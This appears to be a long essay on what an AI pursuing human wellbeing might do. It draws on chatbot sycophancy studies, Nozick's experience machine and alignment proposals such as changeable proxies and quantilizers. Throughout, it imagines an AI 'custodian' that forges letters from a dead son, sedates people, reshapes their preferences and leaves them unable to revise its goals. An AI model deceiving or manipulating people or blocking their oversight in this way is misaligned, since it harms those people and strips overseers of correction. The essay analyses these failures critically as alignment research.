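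*LLMs as Oracles* (2026) describes a three-week study of people who used chatbots to answer subjective questions about themselves and their lives. This use increased significantly among people with a sycophantic chatbot and not among those with a balanced one, but a direct comparison found no difference between the trends, so the study does not establish that flattery breeds dependence. The paper also reports that people favoured the original model's answers over a retrained model's when asked simply which they preferred. When asked to take self-discovery into account, they moved towards the retrained model, but not enough to clearly prefer it.

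*Living with AI Companions* (2026) has the longest follow-up, surveying users of the companion service Character.AI twice, about a year apart. Sustained companionship with AI predicted lower wellbeing, and less contact with other people appeared to explain this. The evidence is weaker than a trial's because the users chose to use a companion, and those whose social lives were already shrinking may have been more likely to keep using one. Only 439 of the 1,182 users answered the second survey, although the researchers adjusted for this statistically. Still, this kind of harm may take longer than four weeks to appear.

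### From a chatbot to a custodian

People can't mark down a harm they haven't noticed. This finding transfers best to a custodian, and it holds however capable the AI is and however long a period each rating covers. If Marta rated the custodian once a year instead of every evening, she would still give it full marks for the forged letters. More power would make the problem worse, since the custodian could also control whatever might lead her to find out.

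The studies are less clear evidence about an AI's goals. A chatbot that flatters people may care about their approval, or training may simply have reinforced a habit of agreeing. The custodian scenario requires an AI that pursues a proxy for welfare and would find new ways to raise it in circumstances unlike its training. Williams and colleagues come closest to showing this, because their chatbot's harmful behaviour carried over to situations it hadn't trained on. But those situations resembled the training ones, and the chatbot took no actions other than talking to users.

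People in these studies approved of the chatbots and sometimes felt better briefly, but their overall wellbeing stayed about the same. None of the studies found an AI that made people lastingly content. A custodian whose proxy was approval could therefore do well with existing methods. If its proxy was Marta's sincere satisfaction with her life, the kind of flattery and companionship in these trials would fail by that standard. It would have to improve her circumstances, lower her expectations or find a stronger way to act on her brain.

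The preference for moderate warmth complicates Yudkowsky's claim that the highest-scoring option usually lies at an extreme. An AI that wanted people to like it, and could adjust only its warmth, would choose a setting around +0.5. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already at about +0.28, so the best companion by this measure would seem ordinary. But Kirk and colleagues varied only one trait, within the range that one model could produce, and did not change the users' brains or circumstances. Yudkowsky's hypothesis concerns a much larger set of options. An AI could be moderately warm while doing something extreme in other ways, and its moderate manner would make it harder for anyone to notice that something was wrong.

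The conclusion a custodian would draw from the fading appeal depends on what it measures and when. A developer who relied on first-session ratings would overestimate the lasting advantage of a warm chatbot nearly threefold. Current training is prone to this mistake because it relies mostly on immediate reactions, as Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*. A custodian that recorded Marta's satisfaction for decades would discover that charm wears off and might stop relying on it. If it instead recorded how much she missed its company, it would count the same month as a success, because that number went up.

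Chatbot users also have protections that Marta would lack. They can close the app, try a competitor or ask a friend. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people saw their friends as much as before but enjoyed it slightly less. The drop was only about a fifth of a point, but it came from three weeks of conversations with a chatbot that had no power over anyone's friends. A custodian could be Marta's companion every day for years and also decide how often her son visited. Even if it never turned her against him, she might enjoy his visits less because the custodian was easier company.

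In 2025 OpenAI withdrew its update because people there could look at the replies, see that they were bad for users, and overrule the ratings. A custodian that judged itself by ratings would have no one above it to do this. If its own testers told it that something felt slightly off, it would have the same reason to ignore them that OpenAI had at first, which was that the users seemed happy.

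## Whether contentment without truth or freedom is a good life

OpenAI overruled its users because its staff thought the flattery was bad for people even when they enjoyed it. A hedonist could ask why a false belief is bad for someone who enjoys it for the rest of her life and never suffers for it. The same question applies to Marta's forged letters. For the past fifty years, philosophers have argued about it mostly through a single thought experiment.

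### Nozick's machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that gives its users any experience they like. A user would feel that she was writing a great novel or making a friend while she floated in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. She would plug in for life, coming out briefly every two years to choose more experiences.

Nozick thought people had three reasons to refuse the experience machine. They want to do things as well as experience doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, whereas someone who has spent years in a tank isn't any particular sort. They also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made. Nozick added a second device, which would turn its users into whatever sort of person they wished to be. He expected people to refuse the experience machine even after using this second device.

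In *The Examined Life*, Nozick (1989) revised the experience machine to remove some reasons for refusing to use it. Friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy now run it, and everyone else can use it too, so nobody has to stay behind to look after others. The user enters for the rest of her life and forgets having entered.

The argument against hedonism runs as follows.

1. If hedonism is true, only the way a life feels from the inside can make it better or worse for the person living it.
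2. The machine offers a typical person a life that feels better than her own.
3. So if hedonism is true, plugging in would be better for her.
4. Most people judge that it wouldn't be, even when they set aside other people's interests and any doubts about the machine.
5. The best explanation is that contact with reality is good for people in itself.
6. So hedonism is probably false.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against skipping step 5 and inferring that something is valuable because most people value it. Most people value wealth, but a person who doesn't value it isn't making a mistake. The argument therefore works only if people make the judgement in step 4 and make it for the reason in step 5. If it succeeds, it also refutes every other theory on which only states of mind matter.

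Baber (2008), in *The Experience Machine Deconstructed*, objects that the thought experiment begs the question. She argues that what people would choose reveals what is good for them only if the desire theory is true, meaning that getting what they want is what makes their lives go well. This seems too strong, because a hedonist can treat considered choices as fallible evidence of what is good without thinking that the choices make it good.

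### What people choose

For decades, philosophers assumed they knew how people would answer Nozick's question of whether to plug into an experience machine. In 2010, Felipe De Brigard reversed the scenario by asking students to imagine that they were already on the machine and could leave. Dan Weijers gave Nozick's scenario to first-year marketing and philosophy students in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013). In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017), Rowland changed one of Weijers's scenarios so that both lives were equally happy. Weijers recruited American adults online for *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018) to test how much family and friends mattered.

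| Situation | Run by | People | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's offer | Weijers | 79 | 84% |
| Already on the machine, with a maximum-security prison outside | De Brigard | 24 | 13% |
| Already on the machine, with a millionaire's life in Monaco outside | De Brigard | 24 | 50% |
| Advice to a stranger who has spent half his life on the machine and had nearly all his best experiences there | Weijers | 77 | 45% |
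| Similar advice, but the stranger would be equally happy either way | Rowland | 81 | 90% |
| A machine for one person, free of illness | Weijers | 140 | 58% |
| The same, after family and friends have all plugged into machines of their own | Weijers | 101 | 32% |

In a study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, 71 per cent refused a shorter version of Nozick's offer, a smaller majority than Weijers found. Most people in both studies refused, as Nozick expected, but their reasons were often irrelevant. About a third of the refusers in Weijers's test resisted the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Others mentioned their responsibilities, and 9 per cent gave reasons such as how depressing it would be to come out every two years. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Guido Löhr found such lapses in 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality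 and 39 per cent of the other people who did.

De Brigard blamed status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, illustrates the bias with an experiment in which researchers rewarded students at random with either a mug or a chocolate bar, then offered them a free swap. Only about 10 per cent accepted. People tend to value a possible gain about half as much as avoiding an equal loss. Someone who refuses the machine may therefore be refusing because she prefers to keep the life she has, and she might be just as reluctant to leave the machine if she were already on it.

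The reversed cases give this explanation less support than their fame suggests. The 13 per cent who chose reality were three students out of 24, and in the scenario they were given, reality was a prison cell. The Monaco result is more striking, but it comes from an equally small group. Basil Smith (2011) criticised the small samples, the use of students alone and the lack of detail about how De Brigard ran the study. He also pointed out that anyone who leaves the machine loses everybody she knows, and wanting to keep one's friends isn't a bias. Smith doubted that surveys could settle the matter, because people filling in a form aren't in the same state of mind as someone who really faces the choice.

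Weijers tried to remove the distortions one at a time. Cutting irrelevant details from Nozick's story lowered refusals by 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger instead of oneself lowered them by another 12, and making the stranger's past half real and half artificial lowered them by 12 more. Refusals fell by about 40 points in all, but only the last 12-point drop directly measures status quo bias. Even that drop may be partly due to people learning that the stranger had enjoyed himself much more on the machine. Weijers concludes that his fairest scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only states of mind matter.

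Rowland thinks Weijers's result is to be expected if people value both pleasure and reality. Someone can think that reality is good in itself and still advise a stranger to give it up for a far more enjoyable life. When Rowland made the two lives equally happy, 73 of 81 people chose the real one. Seven of the other eight had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

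People in this study couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the study badly flawed for that reason. But Rowland asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. A better objection is what the encyclopedia calls the freebie problem. Someone who is 99 per cent sure that only pleasure matters should still choose reality if she loses no pleasure by it, in case she is wrong. Rowland's result is good evidence that people give reality some weight, but not of how much.

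Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, similarly treats the answers as attempts to trade one good against another rather than as direct insights into what is good. On that reading, the experiments' results are consistent with each other. People will give up a limited amount of pleasure for reality, and much of what they want from reality is other people, since about two-thirds would plug in once family and friends had gone.

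### The hedonist's best case

In *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2003), the Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp compares two lives rather than asking what people would choose. P writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries, loves other people and enjoys all of it. Q has been connected since birth to a machine that gives her exactly the same experiences. Crisp admits that most people will recoil from the idea that Q's life is as good for her as P's is for P, but he thinks a hedonist can explain this reaction.

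People tend to get more pleasure by caring about novels, friends and discoveries for their own sake than by aiming at pleasure directly, so a hedonist would expect and encourage such attachments. The belief that achievement matters in itself may be useful but false. There is also some reason to doubt it because of its history. Early human groups presumably rewarded successful hunters with food and status, and children still learn from the people around them to prize achievement. Crisp thinks the value of pleasure depends less on what others admire than the value of achievement does.

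In his last argument, he removes the pleasure and keeps everything else. R writes the novel, makes the discoveries and lives by her own choices, but enjoys none of it. If achievement and freedom were good for people by themselves, R's life should be going rather well for her, but it is hard to see what she gets out of it.

A hedonist can add that Q lacks nothing she could ever miss. Nothing ever seems wrong to her, and her contentment never causes her to suffer later, so anyone who calls her unfortunate must be judging her life from the outside.

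These are serious arguments, but none of them shows that only pleasure counts. Evolution can explain why pleasure attracts us as easily as it can explain why achievement does. R's empty life suggests that the other goods benefit people only if they enjoy them, but this is what hybrid theories hold, and on those theories P is still better off than Q. The argument that Q misses nothing would also imply that a woman who dies painlessly in her sleep at thirty loses nothing, since she never misses the next fifty years. Yet hedonists agree that she has lost something, because they compare her life with the longer one she could have had. They can't then refuse to compare Q's life with P's merely because Q will never notice the difference.

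Some defenders of mental-state theories instead say that reading a real letter from a son is a different experience from reading a forgery, even if the two feel identical, because facts outside the mind help determine what an experience is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that if the world can change an experience's content without the person knowing, it is hard to see why it can't also change the experience's value.

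### The happily deceived businessman

The philosopher Shelly Kagan described a successful businessman who is happy because his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. In a second version of his life, everything feels the same to him, but his family and colleagues are all pretending, each for private gain. Both lives contain the same amount of pleasure, but most people think the first is better for him.

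This example involves no tanks or electrodes, so distaste for them can't sway people's judgment. It also describes something that does happen to people, though rarely so thoroughly, and many would want to know if it were happening to them. Weijers remarks that people without philosophical training often say confidently that an event they never feel can't make their lives worse, but often contradict themselves when asked about someone whose friends insult him behind his back.

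Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer think moral judgments distort such comparisons. In their view, the life people judge better in these pairs also does more for the world, and people mistake that for a benefit to the person living it. The freebie problem also applies, because the businessman gives up no pleasure in the honest version.

A small change to Marta's case answers both objections. Suppose her son is alive and equally happy in two situations, and she does nothing for the wider world in either. In one, he writes to her every week. In the other, he never thinks of her, and the custodian forges letters that she enjoys slightly more because they are slightly warmer than his would have been. A hedonist has to say that the forged letters are better for her. Nobody has tested this in an experiment, but it is hard to imagine many parents agreeing, even though choosing the real letters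 means giving up some enjoyment.

The case still appeals to a judgement that a determined hedonist will reject, but it shows what hedonism implies about a familiar relationship. Anyone who rejects Nozick's conclusion must say that a parent loses nothing when a good imitation replaces a child's love, as long as the imitation never fails.

### How a custodian's illusion would differ

Nozick wanted to test one theory, so he removed everything else that might trouble people. A custodian would put most of it back.

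Nozick says that the machine works, so fearing that it will fail is a mistake within the thought experiment. Marta has no such guarantee, so it would be sensible for her to worry about what would happen to her family or whether the operator was trustworthy. Many of the answers that researchers set aside as distortions would be good reasons to refuse a real custodian.

The same applies to whether the person survives. Ben Bramble has suggested that an experience machine that erased its user's memory of plugging in might end her life and start someone else's. Christopher Belshaw thinks the erasure would have to go deep, since an ordinary person who suddenly found herself writing like Proust would notice something odd. Philosophers can reply that Nozick means the same person to survive, but an AI custodian would actually have to ensure that she did, and might not care whether it succeeded.

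Nozick's user also picks her own experiences, whereas Marta's custodian would pick hers and could change them or switch them off. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kindly master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind whenever he liked. Marta would depend on the custodian in this way even if it never gave her an unpleasant experience. Anyone who puts freedom on the list of goods would consider this dependence bad for her from the start, while a hedonist would consider it harmless until it hurt her.

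It also matters whether Marta is alone in the machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the machine becomes more palatable if its users share one virtual world and make real choices there. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, points to Second Life, an online world in which people already find meaning and fulfilment. If Marta and her son met every Sunday in a simulated garden, their visits would still be real, and she would keep much of what people seem to want from reality. But her son could still argue with her, so a custodian trying to get the highest scores would have a reason to replace him with a copy that never argued.

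Bramble objected in 2016 that no machine could supply the pleasures of friendship, because artificial intelligence was too clumsy with language and facial expressions. That was a poor objection to a thought experiment, and it looks less plausible as a prediction now that people in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues have reported feeling almost as well understood by a flattering chatbot as by the people around them.

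Finally, the illusion might never end. If one person wastes their life by plugging in, others can learn from the mistake, but if a custodian plugged in everyone, nobody would be left to discover it. Children born on the machine would be in the position of De Brigard's students. The illusion would be the only life they had known, and they might defend it as stubbornly as people now defend reality.

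### If Marta agreed

If Marta understands the offer, has decent alternatives and says yes, we can't object that the custodian forced her. Most of the desire theorist's objection also disappears if she wanted the experiences and didn't mind whether they were real. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that desire theories imply that the minority who want to plug into the experience machine would be better off doing so, which makes the machine a bigger problem for these theories than people often suppose. *The Experience Machine* (Bramble 2016) also questions whether the machine is a problem only for hedonists.

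Her agreement wouldn't give her knowledge, achievements or real company. An objective list theorist would say that she had chosen a worse life, even though she was entitled to choose it.

She would also still depend on the custodian. In Nozick's later version she forgets having agreed, so she can't change her mind. A custodian could meet this objection by waking her every few years, telling her the truth and asking again. But it would have to let her leave if she chose to, and keep the outside world good enough that she might want to.

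The experiments show how easily a custodian could get people to agree to plug in. Support among Weijers's participants rose from 42 per cent to 68 per cent when, in the scenario, their families had already plugged in. In the same survey, people who had felt depressed during the past week were more willing to accept, although Weijers tested many possible influences without correcting for multiple comparisons. A custodian could connect the willing first, leaving everyone else with fewer and fewer people around them. Each remaining person could then reasonably choose the machine over loneliness.

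### If only the report is good

Now suppose Marta taps nine and feels nothing, or feels dread. The hedonist defended the machine only because the experiences were excellent, so that defence no longer applies. The other theories don't help the custodian either, since none of them values the record in itself.

Hedonism is therefore a more demanding standard than its critics sometimes suggest. A hedonist would accept the forged letters but not the frightening machine that visits low scorers. She would also object to stimulation if it produced wanting without liking.

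### Drugged, deceived or merely calm

The three theories give different verdicts on the populations a custodian might produce. The table assumes that the drugs really do produce strong pleasure.

| | Drugged into bliss | Living in a rich illusion | Merely calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Excellent | As good as it feels | Close to neutral |
| Desire theories | Bad by people's old wishes, perhaps good by their new ones | Bad for anyone who wants the real thing | Good only for those who want peace and quiet |
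| Objective list theories | Pleasure and little else | Pleasure, with real friendship if others share the illusion | Almost nothing on the list |

Few people seem to find a life of constant pleasure attractive if it offers nothing else. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2021 study in which Kimberly Inglis asked people at a Chinese university about a future where every sentient being is plugged into a machine that gives a constant high like heroin's, with no virtual world. Only 5.3 per cent called it a good future that people should want to bring about. Some may have imagined it as boring or squalid, although the description rules that out.

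People object less to a drug that leaves the rest of life in place. When Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill, the share choosing pleasure rose from 29 to 53 per cent. The pill changes how its user feels but not what she sees, so she can still know her friends and tend her garden. The questions in these two studies differ too much to compare directly, but the contrast suggests that a custodian which kept Marta cheerful and otherwise left her alone would face a weaker objection than one that reduced her to nothing but a pleasure.

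A life of mere calm is poor by every theory of well-being. Crisp observes that the absence of bad feeling can't be a positive good, because "a stone has it". Nozick denied that experience is all that matters, but he thought it mattered a good deal, and he wrote that people would refuse an "anesthetizing machine" as well as an experience machine. A sedated population would have given up reality without getting the pleasure that was supposed to make up for it.

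A very long life could change the hedonist's verdict if calm included a little pleasure. This is the problem of the long-lived oyster, which Kraut (2024) calls McTaggart's oyster. Suppose an excellent human year is worth 1 unit and a year of the oyster's life is worth 0.01. Eighty excellent years are then worth 80 units, and the oyster's total exceeds that after 8,000 years. A custodian that could keep people alive indefinitely might make such a life a real option, though philosophers usually treat it as a fanciful puzzle.

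Crisp compared the oyster's pleasure to "floating very drunk in a warm bath", which is close to comfortable sedation. He thinks a hedonist can resist the oyster's life because people enjoy some things so much more that no amount of mild pleasure would make up for losing them. But he also imagines an angel who changes a person's desires until she wants the oyster's pleasures more than any others. Crisp thinks that to enjoy an experience is to want it while having it, so he accepts that the oyster's life would then be better for her. A custodian able to change Marta's desires could do to her what the angel does.

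### Compared with extinction

A poor life can still be better than none. For death to be better for Marta, the bad in her life would have to outweigh the good, and failing to flourish isn't enough for that. For a hedonist, bliss and a pleasant illusion are clearly better than death, while a blank calm is about equal to it. Most objective list theorists would also prefer the illusion to death, since pleasure is usually on their lists.

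The experiments support the same conclusion. Of Weijers's participants, 42 per cent would choose the machine over their present lives, and presumably more would choose it over dying. Nearly all of De Brigard's students preferred it to prison. Inglis's result doesn't contradict this, because a future can be far from good and still be better than no future.

In online discussions of AI safety, one contributor used a parable about a drugged but living humanity to argue that developers who can't secure a utopia should at least aim for something better than the worst outcome. A reader replied that extinction would be better than living permanently drugged.

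That reader's preference is easier to defend when the outcome is uncertain. Extinction leaves nobody to suffer, but there is no limit to how bad custody could be. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that life under the custodian is worth 1 unit to each person, and a 10 per cent chance that the apparent bliss is endless craving, worth −20. The average is 0.9 − 2, or −1.1, which is worse than extinction if extinction counts as 0. These numbers are invented, and with a 1 per cent chance of craving the average would be positive. Survival also leaves a chance that the custodian will fail or relent and people will recover, though there may be less of them left to recover if it has altered them heavily.

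The comparison hardly applies to some survivors. If the custodian changed Marta so much that the contented woman in her kitchen was a different person, Greenblatt would count Marta as already dead.

Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord ask what humanity as a whole would lose. Bostrom's 2013 paper defines an existential risk as one that threatens extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for a desirable future. One of his examples is a world where machines without conscious experience replace people. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and includes dystopias from which humanity can't recover. He allows that people might want to live in such a dystopia, for instance because they had permanently failed to recognise some kind of harm. A population content with forged letters would fit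 that description.

Calling both a drugged future and extinction existential catastrophes doesn't make them equally bad. Suppose a flourishing future would be worth a million units, a drugged one a thousand and extinction nothing. The drugged future would lose 99.9 per cent of the possible value, and extinction would lose all of it. Those losses are nearly the same size, but the remaining thousand units include everything good in the lives of the people who are left.

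Whether a hedonist should reject Bostrom's and Ord's classification depends mostly on how many people get the drugs, since she doesn't object to the drugs themselves. A custodian that kept eight billion people in bliss and used the rest of the universe for its own projects would waste nearly all the pleasure the universe could hold. If it filled the universe with bliss instead, a hedonist who adds up everyone's pleasure would have to consider the result close to the best possible future, though almost everyone else would call it a catastrophe.

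## Which targets would be harder to counterfeit

Developers have to decide what to train an AI to pursue before philosophers agree about wellbeing, but they can look for a target that sedation, stimulation, manipulation and illusion would fail to meet. Their choice could matter even after an AI takeover, because any concern the AI had for people would probably have come from its training.

### Measuring more of a life

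Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer at least one opt-in chatbot mode trained and tested for users' long-term wellbeing. The company would find out later whether a user regretted a decision, saw her problem more clearly or had got closer to her own goals, rather than ask whether she liked a reply. She could also choose the chatbot's role. A concierge would do as she asked, a collaborator would think the problem through with her, and a coach would challenge her. The coach would have to explain its disagreement, and she could overrule it.

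This would penalise much flattery. If a chatbot tells Marta in March that she was right to shout at her son, and by June she wishes she had apologised, her answer in June counts against the reply in March. But it would not penalise the forged letters, because she can regret only what she finds out about. And if the custodian had shrunk her goals, she could truthfully report that she was meeting them.

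Delayed answers are also hard to train on. By June, Marta has had a hundred other conversations and her son may have moved house, so it is unclear which reply caused a bad outcome. Anderson and colleagues warn that training then shifts towards whatever feedback is plentiful, such as whether people keep talking. Companies that charge by use have little reason to prevent this, since a user may be best off talking to the chatbot less, which would reduce revenue.

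Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, would measure more kinds of outcome, using an index that covers physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing. The index combines people's self-reports with records of their behaviour and living conditions. They would judge an AI system by how much more flourishing there is than there would have been without it, relative to the resources and risks involved. They also want safeguards so that a gain in one area can't hide a serious loss in another.

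Such a safeguard can prevent most of the loss from maximising a single good, even if the minimum levels aren't exactly right. In the earlier example of four goods sharing a budget of 100, a custodian that maximised contentment alone left Marta with a total of 10 out of a possible 20. If it had to keep her knowledge, freedom and friendship each at 4 or more, it could raise her contentment only to about 7.2, and her total would be about 19.2.

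But an index records only signs of these goods. Marta might say that she feels close to her son, and the post office might confirm that she gets 52 letters a year from him, even though he is dead and the AI writes the letters. An index that included the register of deaths would be harder to fake, but only while someone other than the AI keeps the register.

Ruan and colleagues are inconsistent about whether an AI should pursue the index itself. They call flourishing a "governing objective function for AI systems", but they also write that their measure isn't a ready-made reward function, that nobody has calibrated its weights and that it needs trials first. I think the cautious position is better, because an index that people use to check on an AI will probably stay informative for longer than one the AI is trying to raise.

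### Which version of Marta decides

A custodian could instead aim to satisfy people's wishes, which would rule out the forged letters as long as Marta wanted real ones. But the custodian could also change what she wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when an AI's actions affect both the world and the person judging it.

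In their model, θ is a person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Write r(e | θ) for the rating that someone in state of mind θ gives to event e. If the AI adds up the ratings people give at the time, it is maximising

r(e₀ | θ₀) + r(e₁ | θ₁) + r(e₂ | θ₂) + …

and it can raise this sum by improving the events or by changing θ. Their example is Bob, whom an AI could turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob hates the idea at first, so the first exposure scores −100. After that he loves the material, and each further exposure scores 100. Over three steps the total is 100, so an AI that plans at least that far ahead converts him.

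Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person who has two possible states of mind and can't return to the original one after a change. If her long-run average rating would be higher after the change than the best the AI could achieve without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will change her, however much she hates it at first. A custodian might plan centuries ahead. But planning less far ahead doesn't reliably solve the problem, since clickbait gets clicks immediately and loses a website its readers' trust only later.

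They compare eight ways of choosing whose ratings count, applied here to Marta.

| Whose ratings count | What this protects | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Marta's at each moment | How she finds her life as she lives it | Over a long enough period, it pays to make her easier to please |
| Marta's at the end, looking back | Her considered judgement, if nobody has tampered with it | The AI can change her in any way that makes her approve |
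| Marta's at the start | The wishes she has now | She can't outgrow a mistake, and her later self may be miserable |
| Those she would have had without the AI | Ordinary changes of mind | The AI can't help her become wiser than she would have been anyway |
| Marta's at each moment, but the AI may not influence her wishes | Her wishes, completely | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| Marta's now, ignoring the future | Her freedom from long schemes | Tricks that work immediately still pay |
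| An idealized Marta's | Her interests, where her own judgement is poor | Somebody has to decide what counts as ideal |
| Those of every Marta the AI could produce | Each version from doing worse than with no AI | A single dissenting version can veto any plan |

An AI that goes by Marta's earliest wishes seems to gain nothing by changing her later ones, but it could hold her to a wish that makes her miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit about Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served the earlier Derek would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became. Going by what an idealized Marta would want could create the same problem, since giving the real Marta those things might turn her into someone who can't bear them.

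To target the wishes a person would have had without the AI, someone has to know how she would have changed. Once the AI runs everything, nobody lives without it, so there is no one to compare her with.

Consulting every possible Marta would prevent the chain of small agreements that left her content and alone, because the Marta at the start would object to where it led. But a more powerful AI could turn her into more kinds of people, including some who would object to anything, so the rule would permit less as the AI's power grew. It is also unclear what "no AI" would mean for people whose food and electricity the AI already controls.

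Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight either encourage bad influence or are too cautious to be useful, partly because the scores don't show which changes are manipulation. If the AI gave Bob piano lessons that he dreaded until he could play, every score could be the same as with the conspiracy theories, yet most people would approve of the AI's persistence. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved this problem. There is less reason for optimism about a custodian, since ordinary helpers can't rewrite the people they help and usually have to answer to them.

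### Honesty and choice as rules

Developers could also restrict how an AI tries to improve people's lives. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue in *Positive Alignment* (2026) that AI should actively support flourishing as well as avoid harm. But they would let people and communities decide what flourishing means for them. They warn against treating wellbeing as a single quantity to maximise, and they accept guidance from an AI only if the user has authorised it to serve her own higher goals. They also want many separate bodies to oversee AI, so that no single institution controls it.

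A custodian breaks the oversight condition just by holding power over everyone. It might meet the other conditions, but only in form. For example, after ten years of lowered expectations, Marta could write her own definition of flourishing and still ask for too little.

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that benefiting humanity isn't a goal for the models to pursue autonomously. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting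 agency means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves".

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the Spec about whether a model should serve a user's present or idealized wishes. OpenAI writes that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people where they most need its abilities, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines their agency. OpenAI wants the model to point out what a user may have overlooked, such as that she might regret sending an angry email, and then let her decide. The model must not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

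An AI that kept to these rules couldn't forge the letters, and sedating Marta would do little to help her choose and act for herself. OpenAI also tells models not to get around a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly, which would stop a custodian from building a second AI to lie for it. Honest influence is harder to rule out, because the custodian itself would have to judge whether the chain of small agreements strengthened or weakened Marta's ability to choose.

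Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude emphasizes character and virtue more, while OpenAI relies on principles and rules of action. He regrets that OpenAI has played down its earlier guidance to "love humanity", which used to have its own section. Yudkowsky argued against Hibbard that a machine trained to love humans might end up loving smiles. A rule against deception could hold even if an AI's idea of love was wrong in this way. Good character might help in situations that rule-writers did not foresee, so developers have reason to want both.

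### Optimizing less

If counterfeits get the highest scores, an AI that pushed less hard for a high score might never reach them. Yudkowsky thinks a powerful AI needs full coverage, low impact or limited optimization to avoid extremes, unless someone finds another solution.

A goal that included everything people value would rule out every counterfeit. But developers would have to convey all those values to the AI, and even the more forgiving versions of Marklund and colleagues' bound suggest that this could take an enormous amount of information.

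A low-impact AI would avoid large effects on anything people consider important, whether or not they value it. Yudkowsky wrote in 2016 that nobody had a formula for impact that matched the intuitive idea. He added that some perverse solutions don't have a large impact. For example, giving Marta a pill every morning would change very little outside her head.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how much low impact could achieve if someone solved this. If the custodian is allowed to raise Marta's contentment but not to change her other goods, everything it adds is a real gain. In the earlier example, it would stop when her total reached 15.4 instead of going on to reduce it to 10. But her freedom would also stay at 2 units permanently.

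One form of limited optimization is the quantilizer, which the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. It starts from a collection of ordinary plans, such as those a human carer might choose, and the probability that a carer would choose each one. It keeps the top-scoring fraction q of this collection and picks a plan from it at random, following the original probabilities. No plan can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was at the start, so

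expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of an ordinary plan.

Suppose one ordinary plan in a million involves drugging Marta into bliss, and that this plan scores highest. A maximiser would certainly choose it. A quantilizer that picked at random from the top 1 per cent of plans would choose it one time in 10,000. Across eight billion people, that would mean drugging about 800,000, and more if the AI chose again every day. Lowering q, the fraction of plans kept, would make the AI more effective but weaken the guarantee in proportion.

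The guarantee also depends on the ordinary plans being good. In the American nursing homes, 14 per cent of elderly residents had claims for the newer antipsychotics. If a quantilizer learned from those homes and kept the 1 per cent of plans that left residents quietest, the bound would not rule out sedating everyone.

### A target that people can revise

Developers don't need to get a target right the first time if they can keep changing it. In another version of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the human checks the state of the world at regular intervals and either gives the robot a new proxy or switches it off. She chooses the proxy by calculating each good's sensitivity, which is the value a little more of it adds per unit of budget used. For each of Marta's four goods, the sensitivity is 1 divided by twice the amount she has, so the scarcest goods have the highest sensitivity.

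Suppose the custodian has raised Marta's contentment to 9.4 and left her other goods at 2. At each revision, she picks a good she has least of and a good she has most of, and asks the custodian to maximise their sum without changing the rest.

| Goods in the proxy | Contentment | Friendship | Knowledge | Freedom | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before any revision) | 9.4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 15.4 |
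| Contentment and friendship | 6.8 | 6.8 | 2 | 2 | 17.6 |
| Contentment and knowledge | 5 | 6.8 | 5 | 2 | 18.8 |
| Friendship and freedom | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Each proxy contains only two goods. An unrestricted custodian that permanently pursued any one proxy would leave her with a total of 14.1, but three revisions bring her to the best possible life. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this method converges on the best state whenever their assumptions about values and resources hold.

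The guarantee also requires the robot to leave the other goods alone and waste nothing. If the robot might destroy a great deal for a tiny gain, the safest choice is to switch it off immediately. Without the requirement to leave other goods alone, some improvement is still guaranteed, but only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react. In either case, the robot must not interfere with people's ability to change the proxy.

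Manufactured contentment can destroy that ability without anyone taking away the controls. If the custodian raised Marta's contentment to 9.4 with a sedative, she may be too drowsy to ask for friendship, or may no longer miss it. If it used forged letters, she thinks she already has her son's company. Whenever the custodian asks whether she would like anything changed, she says no, so the records would show regular consultation and no complaints, and her total stays at 15.4.

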